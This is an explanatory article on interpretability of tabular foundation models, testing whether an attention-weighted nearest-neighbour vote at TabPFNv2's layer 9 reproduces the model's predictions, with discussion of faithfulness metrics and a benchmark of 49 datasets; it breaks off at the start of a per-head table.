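# Nearest-neighbour votes inside tabular foundation models, and when they match the model's predictions

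## How transformers predict from a table, and how attention can act as a vote

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that fills in missing labels in tables it was not trained on. For example, a table might hold one patient per row, with blood values in the columns and a diagnosis in the last column, which is blank for some patients. The rows with a diagnosis are the context rows, and the rows without one are the query rows. The network takes both as input together and returns a probability for every class for each query row. It does this in one forward pass, a single run of the computation from input to output, without changing its weights. This is usually called in-context learning.

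Older methods start afresh with each dataset. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which led the field on tables for some twenty years, fit a new set of trees every time. A tabular foundation model does all its training beforehand, usually on invented tables. For the model known as TabPFNv2, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, generated around 100 million synthetic datasets, hid some of the labels in each, and trained a transformer to predict the hidden ones. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, write the quantity that such training minimises as

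$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p}\left[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}},D_{\text{train}})\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that generates the synthetic tables, $D_{\text{train}}$ is the set of context rows, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the true label of a query row. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would return the Bayesian prediction for tables drawn from $p$.

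The formula does not refer to similarity between rows, but a trained model might still behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new row by looking at the most similar rows with known labels. If it does, a simple formula computed partway through the network might reproduce the model's own probabilities. This has to be tested on particular models, and the way attention works gives a good mathematical reason to test it.

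### Nearest neighbours, hard and soft

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier sorts the context rows by their distance to the query row, keeps the first $k$, and returns the most common label among them. In the notation of Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, with $\pi(1)$ the closest row, $\pi(2)$ the next, and so on, the prediction is

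$$\arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{y_{\pi(i)}=c\}$$

Only the $k$ nearest rows vote, and their votes count equally. The method needs no training, and its predictions depend on the choice of $k$ and distance measure.

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator of 1964 is a softer version in which every row votes, but more distant rows get less weight. With the common Gaussian kernel, a row at distance $r$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Statisticians call such a method a kernel smoother.

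### One attention step as a soft vote

A transformer represents each item of its input as a hidden vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer (or block) contains attention, which moves information between items, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector.

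In attention, learned matrices turn the hidden vectors into queries, keys and values. A "query" in this sense is a vector, though in what follows it is the query row that supplies it. The dot product of the query vector $q$ with the key $k_i$ of context row $i$ gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

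Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and dividing by $\sqrt d$ stops the scores from growing with $d$. The step then outputs $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$, the average of the values $v_i$ weighted by $\alpha_i$. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

If each row's value is its label, with class A written as $(1,0)$ and class B as $(0,1)$, the weighted average is a pair of numbers that sum to one. The first number is the total attention on rows labelled A, and it serves as the probability of class A. Attention then acts as a vote in which more similar rows count more.

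Attention is exactly a Gaussian kernel smoother, with $\sigma^2=\sqrt d$, if all keys have the same length. Since $\|q-k_i\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|k_i\|^2-2\,q\cdot k_i$, equal key lengths make the first two terms the same for every row, so they cancel in the softmax. Ranking the context rows by dot product, distance or cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) then gives the same order. When the lengths differ, a row with a long key can outweigh a row whose key points more nearly in the query's direction. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer can implement the Nadaraya–Watson estimator exactly.

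*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention uses the labels to learn its measure of similarity, whereas kernel regression uses plain distance in the columns as they stand. Attention can therefore ignore a column unrelated to the label. In a pretrained model the matrices are fixed, but earlier layers have already mixed the context labels into the hidden vectors, so the similarity can still adapt to each table.

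A small example shows the arithmetic. Three context rows have the labels A, B and A, and a layer has two heads.

| Context row | Label | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Vote for A** | | **0.8** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

Head 1 gives A a vote of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Head 2 gives it 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so on its own it would have picked B. The mean is 0.6, so the layer's vote goes to A. Averaging the weights first and then adding them gives the same 0.6, because both operations are sums. In the averaged weights, rows 1 and 2 tie at 0.4 with opposite labels, so the most-attended row alone can't settle the vote, and row 3 decides it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer model that uses this head-averaged vote as its output step.

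### How sharp the vote is

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes how the weights spread. Doubling the scores in head 1 changes its weights from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Doubling them again gives row 1 a weight of more than 0.99. As the constant grows, the weight of the closest row approaches 1, which gives the one-nearest-neighbour rule. As the constant shrinks towards zero, every row's weight approaches a third, so the vote for A approaches 2/3, the share of A in the table.

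Training alone can make attention sharp enough to approximate the one-nearest-neighbour rule. In *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied a single softmax attention layer with its values fixed so that it output a weighted mean of labels. They placed the training points at random on a sphere, so all inputs had the same length, and drew labels that were uncorrelated with position. From a suitable starting point, gradient descent drives the difference between the layer's predictions and those of the one-nearest-neighbour rule to zero. The trained layer also stays close to that rule on other data on the sphere, provided that the nearest row is clearly nearer than any row with a different label.

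In *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) analysed one attention head on regression tasks and proved that the best width of its neighbourhood, and so how sharp its attention should be, depends on the pretraining tasks. If the target function changes quickly from point to point, the neighbourhood should be narrow. If the labels are noisy, it should be wide, so that errors average out. The exponential in the softmax makes this tuning possible. Linear attention leaves it out, so rescaling the scores does not change the relative weights of the rows.

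Attention weights flatten as the table grows, because each additional context row adds a term to the denominator of the softmax. This effect is known as attention fading. Qu and colleagues built a toy task in which the right answer depended on one context row among many distractors. Accuracy with ordinary softmax fell as they added distractors, but it stayed at 100% even with 15,000 distractors when they used their own variant, which rescales the query vectors according to the number of rows.

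The soft vote still differs from the k-nearest-neighbour rule when $k$ is above one. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on rows labelled A, B and B, the soft vote picks A, while a count of the three nearest rows picks B. For two classes, Wu and Cao proved that no single attention layer with fixed weights can match the majority of the $k$ nearest rows on every input, even when the distances are well separated. The result holds for any odd $k$ of at least 3 and a context at least two rows larger than $k$. A hard count ignores how far apart the neighbours are, whereas softmax weights depend on the distances, so a scale that suits one spacing of the rows fails on another. Wu and Cao got around this by running the layer repeatedly, picking out one neighbour and masking it on each pass. The proof covers one layer in one pass, so it places no such limit on a model with twelve layers. For a single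 layer, "attention acts like nearest neighbours" should therefore suggest a weighted vote rather than a count.

### Why a whole model need not vote

The argument so far assumes that the values being averaged are the rows' labels. In a trained transformer, they are learned projections of hidden vectors, which can contain a row's label, its feature values, or quantities that earlier layers computed from the whole table. Averaging these projections produces another vector, not class probabilities. An MLP then transforms that vector nonlinearly, and the next block starts from the result.

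By the tenth block, a context row's hidden vector also contains information gathered from other context rows in earlier blocks. Heavy attention to that row is therefore weak evidence that its own label strongly influenced the prediction.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives a rival account, in which a softmax attention layer can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent. The step adjusts a function to fit the context labels better, and its size depends on the context and on where the query lies. The first step, starting from a function that is zero everywhere, is a similarity-weighted sum over labels, so it would be hard to tell from a vote. Later steps differ because each row's contribution depends on how badly the current function still fits it.

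Some evidence from inside TabPFNv2 also suggests that the model does more than compare rows. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave the model tables in which the target was $a\cdot b+c$ and trained a linear probe, a linear model fitted to hidden vectors, to recover the product $a\cdot b$. The probe succeeded in the middle layers and did worse in the last one. A plain neighbour vote on the raw columns doesn't need that product. But a probe shows only that a quantity is present, and these were regression tasks with clean formulas. The finding also doesn't rule out a later vote, since early layers could compute useful quantities and a late layer could use them to compare rows.

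### Three models

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines three released models whose average accuracies on 49 classification datasets are within about one percentage point of each other. The models are built quite differently, so despite their similar accuracy they may not reach their answers in the same way.

| Model | What one hidden vector stands for | Blocks | Vector width | Row-attention heads | Parameters |
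|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | a cell | 12 | 192 | 6 | 7.2 million |
| Mitra | a cell, or the row's label | 12 | 512 | 4 | 75.7 million |
| TabICLv2 | a row, after compression | 12, after 6 preparatory layers | 512 | 8 | 27.6 million |

TabPFNv2 represents each cell of the table as a token with its own hidden vector, though in the default version one token covers two neighbouring features. Each block applies attention across the columns of a row, then attention across the rows of a column, then an MLP. The attention across rows, called row attention, is the step that matters for a vote. In this step, query rows attend only to context rows, so they cannot influence one another. The label also has a token. In a query row this token starts as a dummy, and the model reads its prediction from that position after the last block. Row attention runs separately for each column and each head,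 so a single query row has many sets of weights over the context rows in every block, and any vote must specify how to combine them. The blocks are numbered from 0 to 11, so "layer 9" is the tenth.

*MITRA* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mitra, which also works cell by cell, with row and column attention in each of its 12 layers. Each row holds its label in a slot separate from the feature tokens. Mitra has no positional encoding, the added signal that a transformer normally uses to distinguish positions, and all columns share one embedding. Changing the column order therefore cannot change the prediction beyond rounding error.

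TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single vector, using three layers that process the table column by column and three more that combine the features of each row. Twelve in-context blocks then work on these row vectors alone, and a two-layer MLP produces the final class scores. For $n$ rows and $m$ columns, compute grows as $n^2+nm^2$, compared with $n^2m+nm^2$ for a cell-by-cell design. Having one vector per row also makes "the nearest row" easier to define, although comparing a query row with a context row is not quite like for like. Qu and colleagues add the label to a context row's features at the start and again before the in-context blocks, so a context row's vector includes its own label while a query row's vector has none.

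These are not the newest models. TabPFNv2 alone has had several successors, including the 24-block versions 2.5 and 2.6, which Biloš and colleagues left out because of their licences.

### What a readout rule is for

A readout rule is a simple formula that turns one layer's attention weights or hidden vectors into class probabilities, skipping the rest of the network. The attention-weighted vote in the worked example is a readout rule, and so is a nearest-neighbour rule applied to hidden vectors instead of raw columns. A third kind, the prototype rule, averages the hidden vectors of the context rows in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the query's vector. Biloš and colleagues present such rules as testable descriptions of a model's behaviour and do not claim that the network literally computes them.

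A rule that reproduced the model's own probabilities could be used to identify the rows behind a prediction. In the worked example, the answer is A because rows 1 and 3 have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which together exceed row 2's weight of 0.4. A doctor could look up those three patients and judge whether the comparison makes sense. The prototype rule is less useful for this because every context row of a class has an equal share in the class average, so no row stands out. The rule must also agree with the model case by case. If it predicts the true labels well but disagrees with the model on individual cases, the rows behind its predictions don't explain the model's.

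The other attraction is being able to predict failures. If a model behaves like a vote over neighbours, context rows that are close to many others will influence many predictions, so wrong labels on those rows should do disproportionate damage. If a model behaves like a prototype rule, anything that distorts distances could cause errors, such as replacing each value in a column by its rank, which keeps the order but discards the spacing. Biloš and colleagues used both expected weaknesses to design attacks on the models. If a rule is tied to one layer, an engineer also knows where to look first when a prediction goes wrong.

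## How to measure whether a readout matches the model

When people say that a readout rule works, they can mean that it predicts the true labels well, that it reproduces the model's own prediction (the native output), or that it describes how the model computes that prediction. A rule that meets one of these standards does not necessarily meet the next.

Suppose a model and a rule each diagnose 85 of 100 patients correctly. They agree on all 100 if they make the same 15 mistakes, but on only 70 if they make mistakes on different patients. Accuracy is 85% either way, so measuring whether the rule matches the model requires comparing their predictions directly, including the wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, since an explanation should account for a model's errors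 as well as its successes.

Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). A readout rule makes its own predictions, so researchers can also measure its fidelity, or how closely it mimics the model's decisions. Fidelity is evidence about reasoning only if models that make the same predictions also reason the same way. That is doubtful in general, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. When Biloš and colleagues call a rule a "faithful surrogate", they are claiming fidelity, which they support with an intervention test.

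### An older dispute about attention

Language researchers began debating a similar question in 2019. Many text classifiers then ended in a single attention step, whose weights over the words seemed to explain the classifier's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. It compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two averaged about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was lower in the recurrent network because its hidden vector for one word also held information about the others. In a transformer's later blocks, a table row's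 hidden vector also holds information about other rows.

They also searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals, and often found some that changed the output by at most 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and chose new ones separately for every text. They instead trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while attending differently. On the film reviews, one such network stayed within 0.022 of the original predictions on average, although its attention diverged from the original by 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69. But a simple classifier that used this network's attention to weight words reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.70, against 0.91 with the original weights. They concluded that whether attention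 counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed dropping the question and using saliency methods instead, which are designed to measure how much each input matters. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

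An attention-weighted vote over table rows is easier to test than an explanation that highlights words, because it produces class probabilities that we can compare with the model's. The two will rarely match exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be some input that exposes a difference. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample.

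### The benchmark

Biloš and colleagues ran their comparisons on 49 classification datasets: 42 from the public repository OpenML, three from the library scikit-learn and four synthetic ones. The datasets have 150 to 2,000 rows, 4 to 256 columns and two to ten classes, with two classes in about half of them. One of the synthetic datasets has random labels and serves as a control. In another ten datasets, with 517 to 1,538 rows, the model predicts a number instead of a class.

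These are small tables, but when Biloš and colleagues repeated the main comparison on six datasets with 1,000 and then about 1,500 context rows, the agreement between the rule and the model hardly changed. They leave very large datasets out of scope.

For the real datasets, 80% of the rows become context and 20% become queries, and on classification tasks the split preserves the class proportions. The model and all the rules receive the same split. Biloš and colleagues repeat each experiment with several random seeds, usually five when comparing readout rules and 20 when correlating the vote with the native output. They average over seeds within each dataset first and then over datasets, so a table of 150 rows counts as much as one of 2,000.

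For the vote they add a null comparison, which shows how much correlation would remain without any real match between rows. They permute the rows at random 1,000 times, recompute the correlation each time, and report

$$z=\frac{r-\text{mean of the shuffled } r}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled } r}$$

A $z$ of 5 puts the real correlation five standard deviations above the shuffled average.

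### Four criteria

Biloš and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful surrogate. The first is a Pearson correlation of at least 0.85 between the rule's probabilities and the native ones, averaged over the 49 datasets. If $p_j$ are the native probabilities and $v_j$ the rule's, with means $\bar p$ and $\bar v$, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)(v_j-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_j(p_j-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(v_j-\bar v)^2}}$$

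A value of 1 means that the points $(p_j,v_j)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. This condition checks that the rule, besides picking the same class as the model, is confident where the model is confident.

The rule's accuracy must also be within three percentage points of the model's, again on average. This would exclude a rule that agrees with the model on easy rows but is less accurate on hard ones. It would not exclude a rule that makes different mistakes from the model, as the example of the 100 patients shows.

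Cohen's kappa covers that gap. It compares the class the rule picks with the class the model picks, row by row, and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_c m_c\,s_c$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of rows on which the model and the rule agree, $m_c$ is the share for which the model picks class $c$, and $s_c$ is the share for which the rule picks it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Biloš and colleagues require a mean kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa doesn't apply to regression tasks, because they have no classes.

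The last condition is that the rule must still match the model after the experimenter disables every part of the network that the rule does not refer to. For a vote at layer 9, this could mean making attention uniform at every other layer. For the prototype rule, it could mean replacing the final hidden vectors with their class means. A rule that matches the model only because both depend on some other part of the network should fail this test.

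Keeping only the named component tests whether it is enough to produce the predictions. This is a stricter test than switching the component off and checking whether the predictions fail. If accuracy collapses without attention at layer 9, the model needs that attention, but it may need much else too. The three numerical scores don't measure whether the published interventions meet the stricter condition.

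### What correlation misses

Pearson's $r$ does not change when the probabilities are rescaled. In the following invented example, both the model and the vote give a probability for class 1.

| Query row | True label | Native probability | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

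Each vote equals one third plus a third of the native probability, so the points lie on a straight line and $r$ is exactly 1. The vote also gives the same class as the model on every row, so the accuracy gap is zero and kappa is 1. It meets all three numerical criteria perfectly, yet it differs from the model's probability by 0.25 on average. A doctor who treats only when the probability exceeds 0.9 would treat the first patient if using the model's probability, but not if using the vote.

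One could correct this vote by tripling it and subtracting one. The correction would then be part of the rule and would need testing on rows that were not used to choose it.

Two further measures pick up the problem. Log loss, or negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the average penalty for giving the true label a low probability:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i(y_i)$$

where $q_i(y_i)$ is the probability given to the true label of row $i$. In the example it rises from 0.14 for the model to 0.47 for the vote. Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether confidence matches accuracy. Of all the predictions made with about 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Biloš and colleagues sort predictions by confidence into 15 bins of equal width and compute

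$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

with $n_b$ the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their mean confidence. The model in the example has an ECE of 0.125, since it is right every time with a mean confidence of 0.875. The vote is also right every time, but with a mean confidence of only 0.625, so its ECE is 0.375.

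The same thing happens with real data. TabICLv2's prototype rule passes the correlation and accuracy conditions on most datasets, but its mean ECE is about eleven times the model's. Biloš and colleagues therefore describe the rule as faithful to the model's choice of class but not to its calibration. Their four criteria include neither ECE nor log loss, so a reader who sees only the verdict "faithful" would not learn that the calibration differs.

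Log loss and ECE respond to different faults. Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A nearest-neighbour rule with $k=5$ can output only multiples of 0.2 from 0 to 1. If none of the five neighbours has the true label, the rule gives that label a probability of zero and the log loss is infinite. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number. If that number is $10^{-15}$, one such row in a hundred adds about 0.35 to the average log loss, which is more than the model's entire log loss in the example. ECE limits the effect of any single row, so a rule can have an acceptable ECE and a very high log loss.

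Both measures compare a rule with the true labels, not with the model. If two predictors have very different ECEs, their probabilities must differ, but their probabilities can also differ when their ECEs are equal, because one could be overconfident by as much as the other is underconfident. Jain and Wallace avoided this problem by comparing probabilities directly, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum over classes of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two classes, it equals the absolute difference in either class's probability, so its average in the example is the 0.25 already computed.

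### Unbalanced classes and pooled probabilities

If 90% of patients are healthy, two predictors with almost no skill can agree most of the time by predicting "healthy". Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and the size of the correction depends heavily on how often each class occurs.

| Predicted classes | Chance agreement | Kappa at 90% agreement | Agreement needed for kappa of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
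| Two, equally common | 0.50 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Two, one of them predicted 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.44 | 96.4% |
| Ten, equally common | 0.10 | 0.89 | 82% |

The benchmark contains all these situations. Biloš and colleagues report that always guessing the most common class would be right 68% of the time on the average two-class dataset, and 29% where there are four or more classes. On ten of the 49 datasets it would be right more than 70% of the time. The highest figure is 93%, on a dataset called pc1, where even a perfect model could beat the constant guess by only seven points. A small accuracy gap there is weak evidence that a rule resembles the model.

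Even with balanced classes, agreement needs a baseline, because good classifiers tend to agree on easy rows. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 pick the same class for 93% of query rows on average, while TabPFNv2 agrees with its own layer-9 vote on only 87%. A five-nearest-neighbour rule on the raw columns, which uses nothing from inside the network, agrees with TabPFNv2 on 81%. So most of the agreement between a model and its readout could come from both being reasonably good at the task.

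Unbalanced classes can inflate Pearson's $r$ too, if the calculation pools the probabilities of all classes into one list. For example, suppose the model gives class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two query rows, while a rule gives 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation for class A alone is −1, since the rule has the order backwards. The class B probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2 for the model and 0.2 and 0.1 for the rule. Including them raises the correlation to 0.96, mostly because both predictors give A a much higher probability than B. A rule that ignored the query rows and always returned 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B would reach 0.99.

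The shuffled null helps expose such cases because permuting rows leaves the class proportions unchanged. On a customer dataset in which 88% of rows belong to one class, the layer-9 vote has an $r$ of 0.976 but a $z$ of only 1.46. If the shuffled correlations follow a normal distribution, about 7% of them would be at least as high. On the dataset "car", which has four classes, $r$ is lower at 0.913 but $z$ is 13.5, so this result is much better evidence that the vote follows the model's predictions from row to row.

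### Averages, counts and thresholds

Three of the criteria are averages over datasets, so a rule can meet them and still fail on many individual datasets. If a rule had an $r$ of 0.95 on 40 datasets and 0.60 on the other nine, its mean would be 0.89, well above the threshold. Accuracy gaps can also cancel out, since a rule that beats the model by ten points on one dataset and loses by ten on another has an average gap of zero. Someone with one table needs to know how often the rule fails, and on what kind of data.

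Biloš and colleagues therefore also count the datasets on which a rule passes, reporting 40 of 49 for TabPFNv2's vote and 43 of 49 for TabICLv2's prototype rule. Their main text presents these as counts of datasets that meet all the criteria, but the appendix shows that they cover only correlation and accuracy, so the vote cannot be said to have passed all four tests on 40 datasets. The appendix reports kappa and the intervention test separately for each model and type of task, mostly as "pass" or "borderline" without a number.

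The appendix also shows how the counts change with the thresholds. Each cell below gives the number of datasets, out of 49, on which the vote passes, followed by the number on which the prototype rule passes.

| Minimum $r$ | Accuracy gap up to 5 points | Up to 3 points | Up to 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 43 / 46 | 42 / 45 | 38 / 41 |
| 0.85 | 41 / 44 | **40 / 43** | 36 / 40 |
| 0.90 | 37 / 41 | 36 / 41 | 32 / 38 |

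Moving either threshold by one step changes the counts by at most five, so the result does not depend on the exact cut-offs chosen. From the loosest combination of thresholds to the strictest, the number of datasets that pass falls from 43 to 32 for the vote and from 46 to 38 for the prototype rule, and a majority pass at every combination. But the sweep varies only the thresholds on the two measures already used in the counts, so it doesn't show how many datasets would pass a threshold on kappa, ECE or the average difference in probability.

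A count of passing datasets also doesn't show how large the failures are. TabPFNv2's vote meets the three-point limit on 40 of the 49 datasets, but over all 49 it is on average 5.0 points less accurate than the model. If both figures describe the same runs, the losses total 245 points, and the 40 passing datasets can account for at most 120 of them, or 3 each. The other nine must therefore lose at least 125 points in total, an average of about 14 each.

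## The attention-weighted vote in TabPFNv2

The readout rule that Biloš and colleagues propose for TabPFNv2 uses only the attention weights at layer 9 and the labels of the context rows. For each class $c$ it gives the probability

$$\hat p(c)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i^{(h)}\,\mathbf{1}\{y_i=c\}$$

where $n$ is the number of context rows and $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the attention that the query row pays to context row $i$ in head $h$. This is the calculation from the earlier worked example, with six heads instead of two.

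Row attention runs separately in every column, and the formula doesn't specify which column's weights to use. Biloš and colleagues use the target column, which holds the labels, when they study what the layer-9 weights depend on, and the vote presumably uses the same weights. The target column is the natural choice because the model's prediction comes from it. Hollmann and colleagues put column attention before row attention in every block. By the row attention of layer 9, ten rounds of column attention could therefore have added the query row's features to its label cell, which starts empty. The context rows' cells in the same column have contained labels from the start, so the attention weights may depend on a context row's label as well as its features.

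To compute the vote, one runs the model and records these weights. The vote does not use the vectors that layer 9 averages with the weights, that layer's MLP, layers 10 and 11, or the output head. It can match the native output only if the omitted computation largely preserves the balance of attention between the classes.

### Where the match begins

Biloš and colleagues computed the same vote from the attention at every layer and correlated it with the model's own predicted probabilities. The correlation is low and roughly flat through layer 8, jumps at layer 9 and stays high through layer 11.

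Choosing a layer after seeing the scores of all twelve usually makes its match look slightly better than it is. This is a minor concern here because the next two layers also match the model's predictions, which would be less likely if the chosen layer's score were due to chance.

The layers before the jump at layer 9 already contain some information about the answer. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) trained a separate output decoder for each layer of TabPFNv2 and five other models, and these decoders predicted well even from early layers.

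### How close the match is

Over the 49 classification datasets, the mean Pearson correlation between the vote and the native probabilities is 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The mean Spearman correlation, which compares only how the two rank the probabilities, is 0.85. The average $z$ against shuffled rows is 6.8, so on a typical dataset the match is far better than chance.

The vote picks the same class as the model on 87.4% of query rows. Its accuracy is 80.4%, against 85.4% for the model. Since they disagree on 12.6% of rows and the model's accuracy is five percentage points higher, the vote can be right where the model is wrong on at most 3.8% of rows. The parts of the network that the vote skips seem to improve accuracy.

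A comparison with TabICLv2, which has a quite different architecture, shows how much of the agreement is specific to TabPFNv2. The layer-9 vote picks TabICLv2's class on 86.2% of rows, almost as often as it picks TabPFNv2's. The two models disagree on 6.6 rows in 100, and the agreement rates imply that the vote matches TabPFNv2 on at most 3.9 of those 6.6, or 59%. So the vote reproduces most of what any good model would predict from the table, but it matches TabPFNv2 much less reliably on the rows where the two models disagree.

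The match also varies a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Pearson $r$ | Spearman | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 7.0 |
| credit-g | 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 6.4 |
| cylinder-bands | 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.5 |
| cmc | 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 6.7 |
| analcatdata_authorship | 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 10.7 |
| analcatdata_dmft | 6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| MIC | 8 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 9.0 |
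| MiceProtein | 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 11.6 |
| LED-display-domain-7digit | 10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 9.8 |

Biloš and colleagues name the ten-class digit datasets as the worst cases. The task in these is to recognise a digit from measurements of its image, and the correlation is 0.71 on mfeat-zernike and mfeat-factors and 0.76 on semeion. But their table includes a lower correlation, 0.50 on analcatdata_dmft. The model gets only 21.6% of rows right on that dataset, while guessing among six equally common classes would get 16.7%. Its probabilities are probably close to flat, which would leave little pattern for any rule to reproduce. The 0.71 on mfeat-zernike is more informative, because the model is right 84% of the time there.

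On some datasets, the Spearman correlation is much lower than the Pearson correlation. With eight classes, most of the probabilities in a confident prediction are close to zero. Pearson's $r$ hardly changes if a class gets 0.002 instead of 0.001, but Spearman's correlation falls when classes are ranked in the wrong order, however small their probabilities. This likely explains the gap on MIC. MIC also has 85% of its rows in one class, which can inflate Pearson's $r$.

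With two classes, the order is usually very good. Biloš and colleagues report scores for eleven two-class datasets, and the Spearman correlation is above 0.9 on all but banknote-authentication, where it is 0.81.

### More classes, weaker match

The mean correlation is 0.93 on two-class datasets, 0.88 on those with three to eight classes, and 0.80 on those with ten. Biloš and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 49 datasets,

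$$r\approx 0.957-0.016\,C$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The line predicts 0.93 for two classes and 0.80 for ten. But individual datasets lie far from it. The correlation between $r$ and $C$ is −0.43, so the line accounts for only about 18% of the variance between datasets. Biloš and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the three group averages but not of single datasets. The vote does better on MIC, with eight classes, than on cylinder-bands, with two.

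They offer two explanations. One is that the vote spreads its weight over all the classes, whereas accuracy depends only on the top class. A vote could then pick the right class and still correlate poorly with the native probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because the vote is also worse at picking the class. On mfeat-fourier, another ten-class digit dataset, it picks the model's class on only 79% of rows.

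The other explanation is that the attention weights have a limited capacity to represent many classes, and the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 compensate. The model would then work the same way on every table, but the vote would capture less of its computation as the number of classes grows. This is plausible because the vote skips those MLPs, but the evidence is indirect. When Biloš and colleagues switched off the MLPs, they reported averages across datasets and did not break the results down by number of classes, so we can't tell whether the late MLPs matter more with ten classes than with two.

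Whether the vote meets the accuracy criterion also depends on the number of classes. The average gap is five points, so the vote fails the three-point limit overall. Biloš and colleagues split the datasets by class count in their summary of the criteria. They rate the vote as passing on tables with few or a moderate number of classes, where they give the gap as two points, and as borderline on ten-class tables.

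These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the 41 datasets with fewer than ten classes lost two points each, they would account for only 82 of the 245 points lost. The eight ten-class datasets would then have to lose about 20 points each, which is far beyond borderline. The two-point gap may apply only to the two-class datasets, because the correlation printed beside it is 0.93, the average for those datasets, whereas datasets with two to eight classes average about 0.91. If the gap does apply only to two-class datasets, all the datasets with more classes would lose about eight points each, and the vote would meet the accuracy criterion only on two-class tables.

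The same summary marks Cohen's kappa as passed on tables with few classes. In the benchmark's two-class datasets, the more common class makes up 68% of rows on average. If the model and the vote both picked that class 68% of the time, they would have to agree on 91% of rows to reach the required kappa of 0.8. Average agreement over all datasets is lower, at 87.4%, but Biloš and colleagues do not report it separately for two-class tables.

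### Six heads that differ

Part of the shortfall may come from how the rule combines the heads. For ten datasets, Biloš and colleagues also computed a separate vote from each head. The table shows how well each head's vote correlates with the native probabilities. The last column gives the correlation for the vote averaged over all six heads, where they report it.

| Dataset | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | All six |
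|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
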